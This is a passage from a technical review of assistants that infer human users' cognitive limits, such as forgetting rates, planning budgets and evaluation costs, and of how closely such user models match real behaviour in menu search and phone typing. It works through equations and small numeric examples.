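The assistant's reward is the task reward minus the cost of its own action:

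$$R_A = r(x_t, a_{H,t}) - c(a_{A,t}).$$

The assistant incurs no penalty for staying silent, a small one for giving a memory hint, and a larger one for giving an action hint. The penalties represent the load on the user's attention and the computation needed to produce the help. Zhu and colleagues chose these penalties rather than measuring them in people.

*When not to help* (2025) instead bases the reward only on correct decisions, with no penalty for intervening. Any reason to withhold advice therefore has to come from its effect on the user's decisions, now or later. The hidden part of the state contains the user's engagement and adherence to advice, and the assistant observes the task context and whether the user's decision was correct. Modelling the effect of advice is harder than adding a penalty, but the designer doesn't have to choose the penalty's size.

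The assistive POMDP is too large to solve exactly, even in a small maze. The assistant's belief covers every possible state of the user's memory, and ten records that can each be intact or lost give 1,024 states for each forgetting rate. The assistant must also choose which observation to mention or which move to suggest. Zhu and colleagues simplified the choice by training a policy to select only the type of help, while a fixed rule fills in the content. An action hint is always the best move for someone who can see the whole task state, and a memory hint is chosen at random from the observations that meet a hand-written criterion for being critical.

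They trained this policy with proximal policy optimisation, as they had for the users. The algorithm may not work on larger problems. *AssistanceZero* reports that the algorithm failed on the games in that paper. It instead trains a network to predict the user's actions and hidden reward, then plans ahead by searching through those predictions.

With simulated users, Zhu and colleagues' assistant rarely gave hints at forgetting rates up to 0.3. It gave many more hints of both kinds between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on action hints from 0.9 upwards. It gave most of its hints towards the end of an episode, just before the user had to choose an arm. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much more reward the users earned with the assistant than without it.

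The paper's explanation for the action hints is that severely forgetful users lose a reminder at once. This doesn't quite follow from its equations. A hint overwrites memory after that step's forgetting, so even a user with a forgetting rate of 1 still remembers the reminder for their next move. Perhaps one move is too few to reach the arm. It's also possible that the policy for such a user responds poorly to a memory because the user never remembered anything in training.

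### An example with two arms

The trade-off is easier to see in a smaller problem with invented numbers. A user sees a cue that identifies the correct one of two arms, and choosing that arm earns 1. Before choosing they take two steps, and on each step they lose the cue with probability $\theta$. They go to the correct arm if they still have the cue and guess otherwise. They keep the cue with probability $(1-\theta)^2$, so their chance of success without help is

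$$(1-\theta)^2 + 0.5\,\big[1 - (1-\theta)^2\big] = 0.5 + 0.5\,(1-\theta)^2.$$

The assistant can stay silent, give a memory hint at a penalty of 0.05, or give an action hint at a penalty of 0.25. The memory hint comes after the first step and restores the cue, so the user then has to remember it only through the second step. Its value is $0.5 + 0.5(1-\theta) - 0.05$. The action hint comes at the junction, where a user who has forgotten the cue follows the hint and a user who remembers the cue ignores it. The user therefore always succeeds, and the value is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

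| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | **0.905** | 0.745 | 0.505 | 0.705 |
| Memory hint | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Action hint | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | **0.75** |

At a forgetting rate of $\theta$, the memory hint raises the chance of success by $0.5\,\theta(1-\theta)$, not counting the penalty for giving it. The increase is 0.045 at forgetting rates of both 0.1 and 0.9, because a user who rarely forgets seldom needs the reminder and one who usually forgets seldom keeps it long enough to use it. The hint helps users between these extremes most. Silence is the best option for forgetting rates below about 0.11, the memory hint from there to 0.4, and the action hint above 0.4. Zhu and colleagues' assistant also moved from silence to reminders and then to direct advice.

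The assistant's choice of hint depends as much on each hint's penalty as on the user's memory. If the penalty for the action hint were 0.15 instead of 0.25, the assistant would switch from the memory hint to the action hint at a forgetting rate of 0.2.

In the last column, the assistant doesn't know which of two users it has. The action hint has the highest average return, 0.75 compared with 0.705 for silence, although it is the worst option for the user with the good memory. The assistant has to average the returns for the two possible users. This differs from planning for one user with the average forgetting rate of 0.5, for whom silence would return only 0.625. If the assistant could find out which user it had, it would stay silent with one and advise the other, and its average return would rise to about 0.83. If there is only one attempt to plan for, the information is therefore worth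 at most the difference of almost 0.08.

### The user as noise and the user as a model

An assistant that learns its transition function by trial and error, without a user model, treats everything the user does as random variation in the environment. Suppose such an assistant works with a large group of people, half of whom forget at a rate of 0.1 and half at 0.9. It will find that giving a hint has the highest average return and will give hints to everyone.

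An assistant with the user model starts from the same choice, but it can do better because it has two possible explanations for the user's behaviour. If it stays silent once and the user picks the correct arm, the probability that this user has the good memory rises from 0.5 to 0.64. Silence is the best option for the next attempt once that probability passes 0.61. The assistant learns nothing about the user's memory from giving the action hint, because both types of user then end up in the correct arm.

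Treating the user as noise also breaks the Markov assumption, because a user's chance of turning the correct way at the junction depends on how long ago they saw the cue and whether anyone has reminded them, and the task state includes neither. Gori and colleagues give two remedies. The designer can add past states to the present one, which makes the problem larger, or add hidden variables that summarise the user's memory. The second remedy leads to $h$ and $\theta$, and designers in interface research have mostly implemented it by building an explicit cognitive model.

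Gori and colleagues describe this division of labour as a "two-agent view for the modeler, single-agent view for the agent." The designer thinks about two agents and writes down what the user perceives, remembers and wants. The running assistant solves a one-agent problem, and may use the same planning algorithm as an assistant that treats people as noise. Its transition function is different, because it attributes some of the apparent randomness to a cause that the assistant can estimate.

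An assistant can do harm if it ignores the user and recommends whatever is best for the task. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a two-step example. A user can take a safe option worth 0.5 or enter a risky path, where a second choice brings either +1 or −1. Without help, the user takes the safe option, and on the risky path they would choose at random. The best course in the task is to take the risky path and then collect the +1.

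Suppose the assistant recommends this course and the user accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$. The average return is

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}.$$

For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, this is less than the user would have earned alone. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it is about 0.44. The assistant persuades some users to take the risky path and then fails to persuade them to make the correct second choice.

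To avoid this, Dieckow and Murena have the assistant plan with a modified transition function. If it suggests $\hat a$ in state $s$, the next state follows

$$T_{\theta,\alpha}(s' \mid \hat a, s) = \alpha\, T(s' \mid \hat a, s) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{a} \pi_u(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid a, s).$$

The user follows the suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows their own policy $\pi_u$. This is the same kind of embedding as $T_A$, for a user without memory. An assistant that plans with this embedding recommends the safe option to anyone who accepts less than half of its suggestions. Dieckow and Murena prove that such help never leaves the user worse off than no help, provided the user's parameters are correct. In a grid world with 20 simulated users, this approach also earned more on average than recommending the best move for the task, particularly when acceptance was low.

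Zhu and colleagues' assistant is only partly protected against this problem. It takes the user into account when deciding when to speak, but its action hints always give the best move for the task. The assistant can learn to keep quiet where such advice tends to backfire, but it can't recommend a safer move that the user is more likely to carry out.

### What the reduction assumes

The most important assumption is that the user's policy is fixed or changes in a known way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact correspondences between games and single-agent problems from superficial ones. Treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies are frozen, but not during a training run in which all the agents' policies change at once, because the transition function then changes while the assistant is learning it.

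The designer can still model a user whose behaviour changes by including whatever changes in the state, along with a rule for how it changes. Suppose a user follows action hints with probability $m$, and a bad hint halves $m$. The probability of each change depends only on $m$ and the events of the current step, so adding $m' as another hidden variable gives the assistant an ordinary POMDP again. In one of Dieckow and Murena's simulations, acceptance of suggestions decayed exponentially, and the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical states.

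Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, apply this idea to a person and a software agent who have to trap a moving target between them. They start from a Dec-POMDP, put a Boltzmann-rational human policy into the transition function and treat the person's chosen target as the hidden state. They build three assistants, each based on a different assumption about that target. The first assumption is that the person never changes target, so the assistant supports their choice. The second is that the person already knows the best target, so the assistant heads for it. The third is that the person infers the assistant's target from its movements and may switch, so the assistant moves in a way that makes the better target easy to recognise. In an experiment with 100 people, the third assistant guided participants towards better plans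 while letting them feel they were still in control.

By the same reasoning, the assistant can become part of the human's environment. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) builds a single-agent POMDP for the human to prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world. If the assistant updates its policy between games, the human also needs to know its initial policy and its update rule.

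The harder case is a user who responds to the assistant's policy as a whole. In the formula for $T_A$, the user's choice depends on the assistant's current action $a_A$, but not on what the user expects the assistant to do later. A real user who has learned that a reminder always comes at the junction may stop taking extra looks at the object. The transition function then depends on the assistant's policy, and the policy that was best for the old transition function may not be best for the new one. Zhu and colleagues' simulated users cannot adapt this way because they trained alone, so they value every action as though no help will come.

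The assistive POMDP also requires the forgetting rate to stay constant, so modelling a user whose memory gets worse as they tire would take another hidden variable. The assistant must be given a model of the task, of what the user can perceive and of how the user's memory works, except for the value of $\theta$. It must also be given the user's goal, which is easy in a maze but harder at home, where someone opening drawers might be looking for a phone or scissors.

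## Learning a user's limits while helping

An assistant that knows how forgetting works in general, but not how quickly its user forgets, can estimate the rate from what the user does. In the two-arm task, the assistant starts with even odds that the user forgets at a rate of 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose it stays silent and the user turns the wrong way. The probability of this is 0.095 for a user with the good memory and 0.495 for a user with the bad one, so Bayes' rule gives

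$$P(\theta = 0.9 \mid \text{wrong turn}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.495}{0.5 \times 0.495 + 0.5 \times 0.095} \approx 0.84.$$

The action hint remains the best option, with a value of 0.75 against 0.57 for silence. A right turn is enough to make silence the best option.

A wrong turn is much stronger evidence about the user's memory than a right one, because a user who remembers nothing still guesses correctly half the time. One wrong turn multiplies the odds that the user has the bad memory by 5.2, while one right turn multiplies the odds of the good memory by only 1.8, so the assistant needs three right turns to offset one wrong turn.

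The action hint reveals nothing about the user's memory, so an assistant that always chose the best option for the next attempt would start with that hint and never learn which kind of memory the user has. Staying silent on the first attempt lowers the average reward for that attempt by 0.045. With three attempts, the benefit of learning about the user doesn't quite make up for this loss. With four, the best plan is to start in silence and switch to the action hint after the first wrong turn. This earns about 3.04 in total, compared with 3.00 for giving the hint every time, but about one in ten users with the good memory will take a wrong turn on the first attempt and then get three hints they don't need.

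### Estimating the forgetting rate and the memory together

In the T-maze, the assistant sees every step, so it can learn from a return trip before the user reaches either arm. But the user's action depends on what they remember at that moment as well as on how quickly they forget, and the assistant can see neither. It has to estimate both together. Let $D_t$ be everything the assistant has observed up to and including the user's action $a_t$. With $h_t$ for the user's cognitive state, the probability to calculate is

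$$p(h_t, \theta \mid D_t) \propto \pi(a_t \mid h_t; \theta) \sum_{h_{t-1}} f_\theta(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})\; p(h_{t-1}, \theta \mid D_{t-1}).$$

The last factor is the assistant's previous estimate. The sum updates that estimate for one step of decay in the user's memory, and the factor in front gives more weight to combinations of memory and forgetting rate that make the user's action likely.

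The sum covers every memory the user could have, and the number of possible memories grows with each step. Zhu and colleagues report that the exact calculation after $t$ steps requires computation on the order of $|S|^t\, t!$, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the task. They use an approximation, nested particle filtering, for which the computation grows only in proportion to $t$, $|S|$ and the number of guesses the assistant keeps.

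A particle filter represents a probability distribution by a set of weighted guesses, or particles. The nested version has two layers. Each outer particle is a forgetting rate, and it comes with its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about what a user with that rate remembers now. When the user acts, the assistant goes through the following steps:

1. It runs each guessed memory forward by one step, so that some records disappear at the rate in question.
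2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe.
3. It looks up how likely such a user would be to take the action it has just seen, and multiplies the weight of the inner particle by this likelihood.
4. It multiplies the weight of each forgetting rate by the average likelihood across its inner particles, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.

We can apply this to the two-arm task with ten inner particles for each rate. After two steps, a user still has the cue with probability 0.81 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.01 at a rate of 0.9, so we assume that eight of the ten guessed memories contain the cue for the low rate and none do for the high rate. The user now takes the wrong arm. A user who had the cue would never do this, and a user without it would do it half the time. The average likelihood is therefore 0.1 for the low rate and 0.5 for the high one, which makes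 the probability of the high rate 0.83. The exact answer was 0.84, and more particles would bring the estimate closer. Among the ten memories for the low rate, the two without the cue now have all the weight, so the assistant infers that even if this user has a good memory, they forgot the cue this time.

Zhu and colleagues chose the nested version because each forgetting rate requires training a separate user policy. With eleven policies trained in advance, the filter only has to look up probabilities. A method that tried new rates as it ran, such as particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, would need to train a new policy for each one.

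### How well the filter recovered the rate

All the users in these tests were simulated. Zhu and colleagues drew each user's forgetting rate from the eleven values and had the assistant watch, without helping, for 100 steps spread over several attempts at the maze. They measured error as the distance between the true rate and the mean of the assistant's estimated distribution. Answering 0.5 for every user would give an average error of 0.27. The filter's final error, averaged over all eleven rates and five random seeds, was 0.0087, with a standard error of 0.0035. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three attempts. By step 45, the error was 90% lower than after the first step, and by step 78 it was 95% lower.

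In an example with a true rate of 0.4, the assistant's estimate shifted a good deal after the user's first action. It then moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while before settling on 0.4, because users with these two rates often act alike. The effect of confusing them depends on the help the assistant can give. In the two-arm task, the memory hint and the action hint are equally good for a user with a rate of 0.4, so mistaking that rate for 0.6 does no harm. At 0.6 the memory hint is worse by 0.10, and an assistant that takes the rate to be 0.4 may choose the worse hint.

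The filter also worked at most levels of noise in the users' choices. It was clearly slower, and had a larger final error, only at the noisiest of five settings, because a nearly random action reveals little about memory.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the assistant to help, they gave it the filter's estimates, never the true rate. It learned to stay nearly silent for mild forgetting, give both kinds of hint for moderate forgetting, and give mainly action hints for severe forgetting, so the estimates must have been good enough to tell these groups apart. In one representative run, users with rates of 0.4 and 0.6 both got occasional memory hints, while a user with a rate of 1 got only action hints. Confusing 0.4 with 0.6 can have done little harm here, because the assistant treated both users much the same.

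The small error is limited evidence of how well the method would work with people. The assistant had the exact policy that generated the simulated users' behaviour, and its starting probabilities matched the distribution from which Zhu and colleagues drew those users. It only had to work out which of eleven known rates each user had. The results do show that the algorithm works and that behaviour in this maze carries enough information to tell the rates apart. Had the filter failed, there would have been little reason to try it on people. The results also give a best case for how quickly an assistant could learn.

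The test can't show that a person's behaviour would settle on one rate, or that the rate would predict what they did next. The filter would produce a rate for anyone, including someone who made wrong turns out of boredom, and with a person there is no true value to check it against. The error figures also come from unassisted users, whereas an assistant that keeps giving action hints sees fewer free choices to learn from.

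### Three planners that infer other limits

Users have many limits besides forgetting. Çelikok and colleagues built an assistant that learns from the user's overrides. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that gives advice without initially knowing what the user wants. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) deals with users who find some proposals too hard to evaluate. All three studies tested their planners only on simulated users.

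| | What the assistant infers | What it learns from | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çelikok and colleagues | Steep discounting of delayed rewards or misjudged probabilities, and the cost of overriding | Whether the user overrides each action | Two grid worlds, 19 random seeds |
| De Peuter and Kaski | The user's reward function and one bias | What the user does after each piece of advice | Planning a day trip (75 runs) and managing stock (20 runs) |
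| Zhu and colleagues (proposals) | The user's preferred goal, the cost of evaluating a proposal and the consistency of the responses | Acceptances and rejections | Two small graph tasks, 200 random seeds per condition |

In Çelikok and colleagues' set-up, the assistant announces an action, and the user either lets it happen or replaces it at a cost $c$. Their simulated user expects the assistant to behave sensibly from the next step on, and so overrides exactly when

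$$V(b) - Q(b, a) > c,$$

where $V(b)$ is the value of the user's preferred action and $Q(b, a)$ the value of the assistant's, both by the user's own lights. Each override tells the assistant that the two differ by more than $c$, and each acceptance that they don't.

One user in the paper wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to a doughnut shop on the way. The user discounts a reward $t$ steps away by the factor $1/(1 + \gamma t)$, which can reverse a preference as the reward gets closer. For example, suppose $\gamma = 7.5$ (one of the paper's values), a doughnut is worth 6, and the vegan meal, three steps further on, is worth 10. When the doughnut is five steps away, it counts for 0.156 and the meal for 0.164, so the user plans to walk past. One step from the shop, the doughnut counts for 0.71 and the meal for 0.32.

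The assistant drives the car and doesn't know $\gamma$ or $c$. It first tries the shortest route, which passes the shop, and a user with a moderate cost of overriding takes the wheel. The assistant learns from this and on later trips takes a detour that is two steps longer, which the user accepts because saving two steps isn't worth an override. If the cost of overriding is very low, the user insists on the doughnut every time and the assistant can't help.

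Çelikok and colleagues note that many combinations of $\gamma$ and $c$ lead to the same behaviour, so the assistant only has to identify which group its user belongs to. This makes inference easier, but it also means that a successful assistant may have a poor estimate of the parameter values.

In the other task, the simulated user believed that diagonal moves always fail, although they fail only one time in ten. The assistant identified this error and the penalty for overriding within about ten of the 100 steps. It then earned more than both the user alone and an assistant that ignored the user. When the assistant had the wrong probabilities and the user had the right ones, the assistant learned a better policy from the user's overrides.

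An assistant that knows a user's limit can't always work around it. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones, using a sensor that is more reliable close up. The user wrongly thinks the sensor is poor. When a reading from a distance convinces the assistant, it hardly changes the user's mind, so the user won't let the rover pick up the rock. The assistant could repeat the reading until the user believed it, but this may take longer than driving to every rock.

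### Learning from advice and proposals

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant has more to find out, because the user's reward function is also unknown. In their user model, the user first picks an action $a$ by a softmax rule, then considers the advice $a'$ and switches to it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a)]\big)}.$$

The hat on $\hat Q$ means that the user values actions using their own view of the problem, which may be mistaken. The assistant plans by simulating many possible futures, each with a different guess about the user's reward and bias. This lets it account for the value of advice that different kinds of user would respond to differently, since their responses help it infer their reward and bias.

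In the day-trip task, the user chooses sights from a list of 100. Roughly half of the simulated users would only consider adding sights within 500 metres of their current route, a form of anchoring. From 18 interactions onward, advised users had significantly better trips than users whose assistant learned what they wanted and then took over. In the stock task, users planned as though demand would be higher or lower than its average. Advised users earned 185.5 on average, compared with 123.7 without help and 165.6 for the best assistant that took over. An assistant that knew the true reward function and made all the decisions earned 187.6.

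De Peuter and Kaski think the day-trip gain comes more from users being able to ignore bad advice than from better inference. An assistant that has taken over carries out its own mistakes. The advising assistant did estimate users' rewards a little more accurately, but they consider the difference too small to explain the result. Learning about the bias also helped, since after 11 interactions the advising assistant that inferred it did better than those that assumed either that nobody was anchored or that everybody was.

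The 2026 proposal paper deals with a limit familiar to anyone who has received a very long edit to a short document. The user accepts or rejects each proposed change, and the probability of acceptance is

$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Here $\Delta V$ is what the user would gain from the change, $d$ is its distance from the present state, $g$ converts distance into difficulty, $\rho$ is the user's cost of evaluation and $\kappa$ is how consistently they respond. With $g(d) = d^2$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, a change worth 3 at a distance of 4 has a 14% chance of acceptance. A change worth only 2 at a distance of 2 has a 69% chance.

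Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the user will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about $\rho$. Everyone can easily evaluate a very small change, and everyone rejects a huge one, so the assistant learns little about this user from either. The response is hardest to predict where acceptance and rejection are equally likely, but its sensitivity to $\rho$ is still rising with distance at that point. In their example, where the gain equals the distance and $\rho = 0.5$, the two responses are equally likely at a distance of 2, but the most informative proposal is at about 3, where the user accepts fewer than one time in five.

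Their planner looks two proposals ahead and takes into account what it would learn from the first response. They tested it in a task where the user wants to reach the end of one of four branches within five proposals. When evaluating proposals took the user a lot of effort, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of episodes. A planner that learned how much effort evaluation took but looked only one step ahead succeeded in 21.5%, barely more than the 20% for one that assumed a typical level of effort for everybody. When evaluation took little effort, the one-step planners did well and looking further ahead brought no gain.

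But an even simpler planner beat the main one in the same task, succeeding in 76.5% of episodes. It also looked two steps ahead and learned from actual responses, but while planning it assumed it would learn nothing from the first response. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in this task already produce informative responses, so there was little need to plan for them. This would explain equal results, but not why the main planner's success rate was 25 percentage points lower. In a second task, which they designed so that testing the user's preference early would help, the main planner succeeded in 81.5% of episodes, against 55.5% for the simpler one. Planning to learn seems to help in some tasks and hurt in others, at least with such a short lookahead.

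### Inferring how far ahead someone plans

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate how much planning people do before they act. They work from records of behaviour and don't build an assistant. In their model, a person searches for a good move for a limited time, the budget $\beta$, and then acts on the best answer so far. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

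$$\sum_\beta p(\beta \mid \eta)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, \beta),$$

where $R$ is the reward function and $\eta$ describes how budgets vary within a person or group. The sum would be expensive if each budget needed a separate search. But many search methods improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point, so one long search yields the answer for every shorter budget on the way.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. As in the T-maze tests, they generated the data with the same model they used for inference.

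On data from people, the model's advantage in prediction nearly vanished. One dataset covered about 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. It did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version when rounds were grouped by difficulty. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, and the best rival predicted 43.8%.

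The estimated search budgets were larger for chess players with higher ratings, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. The fitting procedure didn't require this pattern, so it is some evidence that the budgets reflect how much people think. Tests on simulated users can't provide such evidence. However, the estimates describe groups, and an assistant would have to learn about one person from far fewer moves.

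### Forgotten or unwanted?

The assistant in the T-maze knows what its user wants. In most real tasks it would not, and then a limit can look like a preference. Suppose someone cooks dinner every evening and never adds salt. A reminder would help if they keep forgetting it, but would annoy them if they don't want it. If both explanations predict the missing salt equally well, an assistant that starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after a hundred dinners.

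A reminder could help the assistant tell whether the person forgot the salt or doesn't want it. Suppose nine in ten people who had forgotten would add salt after a reminder, but only one in ten of those who don't want it would. If the person still leaves it out, the probability that they had forgotten drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the assistant can stop reminding them.

This inference relies on an assumption about what a reminder does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They divide an agent into a reward function, which defines what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. We can observe only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. The cook might plan perfectly and want salt only on evenings with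 a reminder. They might instead want salt only on evenings without a reminder, but always do the opposite of what they want. Or they might have no wants and follow a fixed routine. Each of these pairs can match the cook's behaviour in every situation, with or without reminders, so no further observation can rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these contrived ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any program that describes a pair fitting the behaviour can also generate that behaviour, and a few extra lines then turn it into one of the contrived pairs. The contrived pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. A true account of a person, with their particular weaknesses and wants, could well be longer. The mistake can be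 serious, because an assistant that took the cook for a perverse planner would try to give them the opposite of what they want.

The argument resembles the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but it concerns more than accurate prediction. The contrived pairs all predict the cook's behaviour perfectly, yet they differ in what would count as helping.

Work on bounded users restricts in advance both the planner and the reward function that could explain a person's behaviour. Computational rationality rules out the perverse planner and the fixed routine because it assumes that people do the best they can within specified limits. The modeller then restricts the reward function, for instance by assuming that what a person wants stays the same when the difficulty of the task changes. Jacob and colleagues give an example of how this helps distinguish a person's limits from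 their goals. An agent walks to an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, even though that route is not longer. No fixed reward function makes all of these choices optimal. A short planning horizon explains them, and suggests that an assistant could help by pointing out the first turn towards the orange star.

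A similar test works in the proposal model. Suppose one user would gain 5 from a change but finds it hard to evaluate, with $\rho = 0.5$, while another would lose 2 from it and evaluates it easily, with $\rho = 0.0625$. At a distance of 4, with $\kappa = 1$ and $g(d) = d^2$ as before, both reject the change 95% of the time. If the assistant can find a version with the same value to each user at a distance of 1, the first user accepts it 99% of the time and the second 11% of the time. Similarly, if one of De Peuter and Kaski's travellers turns down a museum 600 metres away, they may dislike museums or may be anchored to the present route. The assistant could find out which by suggesting a similar museum round the corner.

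In the branching task, one comparison planner treated every rejection as evidence about what the user wanted. When evaluation was demanding, it did not reach the user's goal in any of 200 episodes. It also proposed distant changes regardless of their difficulty, so misinterpreting rejections was only part of the reason it failed.

Once the assistant knows the form of a user's limit, it can use that knowledge to help infer what the user wants. De Peuter and Kaski cite a finding by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan that biased behaviour is sometimes more informative about rewards than optimal behaviour. For example, when a forgetful user in the maze walks back to check the object, the assistant can learn how many extra steps the correct arm is worth to them.

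This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the missing assumptions have to come from somewhere other than observed behaviour. The reply is convincing to the extent that the assumptions are true of the person being helped. The simulated users were built to satisfy them, but the cook may not. If the cook adds salt after a reminder just to be agreeable, the assistant will infer that they had forgotten it and will remind them again next time.

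## How closely these models match real behaviour

The simulated users in the last section had exactly the kinds of limits that their assistants' user models assumed. To find out whether people have these limits too, researchers have mostly run studies without an assistant. They run a user model on a task that people have done and compare the results.

A model can match real behaviour in four ways. A model of someone typing on a phone matches averages if it types at the average speed of a group of people. It matches individuals if the modeller can estimate one person's cognitive bounds from some of their typing and then predict the rest. It matches behaviour in new conditions if the modeller can move the keys, recalculate the best policy and correctly predict how people will type, without refitting the bounds to data from the new keyboard. It matches reactions to an assistant if it correctly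 predicts how people's typing changes once software starts correcting their mistakes.

A group's average behaviour is the easiest for a model to match. If half of a group types 20 words per minute and the other half types 40, a model that types 30 matches the group's average but none of its members. That may be enough for a designer choosing a keyboard for the general public, but an assistant that helps one person needs a model of that person that stays accurate once the help begins.

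### Finding a command in a menu

*The Emergence of Interactive Behaviour* (Chen, Bailly and colleagues, 2015) models how people look for a command in a menu. At each step, the simulated user can look at an item, select the item they are looking at or leave the menu. They can read only the item they are looking at, but they can usually tell the length of the items just above and below it. A correct selection earns 10,000 points, a wrong one loses 10,000, and each millisecond loses one. The modellers used reinforcement learning over 20 million practice searches to find the best policy.

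The modellers compared this simulated user with people in two earlier experiments. In one, people searched menus of 8 or 12 items arranged alphabetically, in groups of related items or in no order. The modellers took the limits of vision from earlier research, adjusted them for the size of the items on the screen, and let the simulated user practise on menus like those in the experiment, without fitting anything to the participants' eye movements. One input wasn't fully independent, since the 400-millisecond length of each look came from the other experiment.

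The main comparison was the share of looks that fell on the target for each target position in the menu. The model accounted for 84% of the variation between positions in alphabetical menus, 80% in grouped menus and 65% in unordered ones. Its predictions for grouped menus peaked at the first item of each group, because the simulated user had learned to judge a group by its first item. The model predicted badly when the target was at the top of an unordered menu, and it exaggerated the effect of alphabetical order. It correctly predicted the direction of the effects of menu length and order on search times, but not their size.

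The model thus matches averages fairly well for where people look and less well for how long they take. In *An adaptive model of gaze-based selection*, Chen, Acharya and colleagues (2021) report a similar success for people who select a target on a screen by resting their eyes on it. Their model simulates a user with the limits of human vision and movement, and it reproduces earlier findings on how target size and distance affect performance.

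A model can match people's average behaviour without searching the way they do. *Inefficient eye movements*, by James and colleagues, describes a puzzle in which two different models of visual search both need about as many looks as people do to find a target. One model chooses each look for the information it is expected to bring. The other draws eye movements at random from a fixed population, regardless of what the searcher has already seen. If an assistant ruled out half of the scene, the first model's searches would no longer cover that half, but the second model's would not change.

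*Gazing at Rewards* (Wang et al., 2025) also provides evidence that people can come close to the best possible performance. In its experiments, people searched for targets of different values. They looked more at areas with higher average rewards and spent longer on the more valuable targets, and their total rewards approached the upper limit for an optimal searcher. This supports assuming optimality in tasks with clear rewards on the screen, but the assumption may not hold where people have to work out for themselves what is worth looking at.

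### Typing on a phone

Typing allows a more detailed test because typists use their eyes both to guide the finger, since a touchscreen has no keys to feel, and to check the text for mistakes. In *Touchscreen Typing As Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues (2021) modelled a typist who learns when to look at the keyboard and when to look at the text. They took every parameter from earlier research or the task itself, and fitted none to people's typing. They compared the simulated typing with that of 30 participants who had each copied 20 sentences.

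*CRTypist* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) is a successor that works from images of the keyboard. Its typist has three cognitive bounds: how long it takes to recognise what the eyes are looking at, how accurate the finger is, and how quickly the typist loses confidence in the text. This confidence is $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time since the typist last checked the text and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. Zhu and colleagues point out that models of this type seldom include a limited memory, so of the models tested with people, the typing models are the closest to the forgetful user in the maze.

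Shi and colleagues fitted the three bounds to data from the same 30 participants, looking for the values that brought the simulated speed, backspaces and glances at the text as close as possible to the participants'. The table gives the results for one-finger typing, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | People | 2021 model, nothing fitted | 2024 model, three bounds fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
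| Words per minute | 27.2 (3.6) | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| Milliseconds between key presses | 381 (51) | 399 | 366 |
| Backspaces per sentence | 2.6 (1.8) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Glances at the text per sentence | 3.9 (1.5) | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Time looking at the keyboard | 70% (14) | 87% | 71% |
| Errors left in the text | 0.6% (0.7) | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues call a prediction good if it lies within one standard deviation of the participants' mean. The model's predictions meet this criterion on eight of their ten measures. The exceptions are the time spent looking at the keyboard and the distance the finger travels, which the model underestimates by 2.4 standard deviations.

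This criterion is generous, because about two thirds of people would pass it too. Passing shows that the simulated typist could be one of the group, but it is a weak test of whether the model has the average right. With 30 participants, the standard error of their mean speed is 3.6/√30, or about 0.66 words per minute, and the model is off by 2, about three times that. Even so, a 7% error in speed is small for a model with nothing fitted to the data. The error in backspaces is much larger, at 43%.

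The 2021 model also reproduces how the measures vary together. When people use more backspaces in a sentence, they type it more slowly. The standardised regression coefficient between backspaces and speed is −0.75 in the human data and −0.81 in the simulation. Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues compared twelve such coefficients. All had the same sign in the human and simulated data, and nine differed by no more than 0.2. These relationships are useful additional evidence because a model could match every average in the table and still get them wrong.

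Fitting the bounds improved the match in four rows of the table. It worsened the match for glances at the text, even though this was one of the three measures used for fitting. The best evidence for the 2024 model is probably the time spent looking at the keyboard. The model came within one percentage point of people on this measure, which the fitting didn't use.

### One typist at a time

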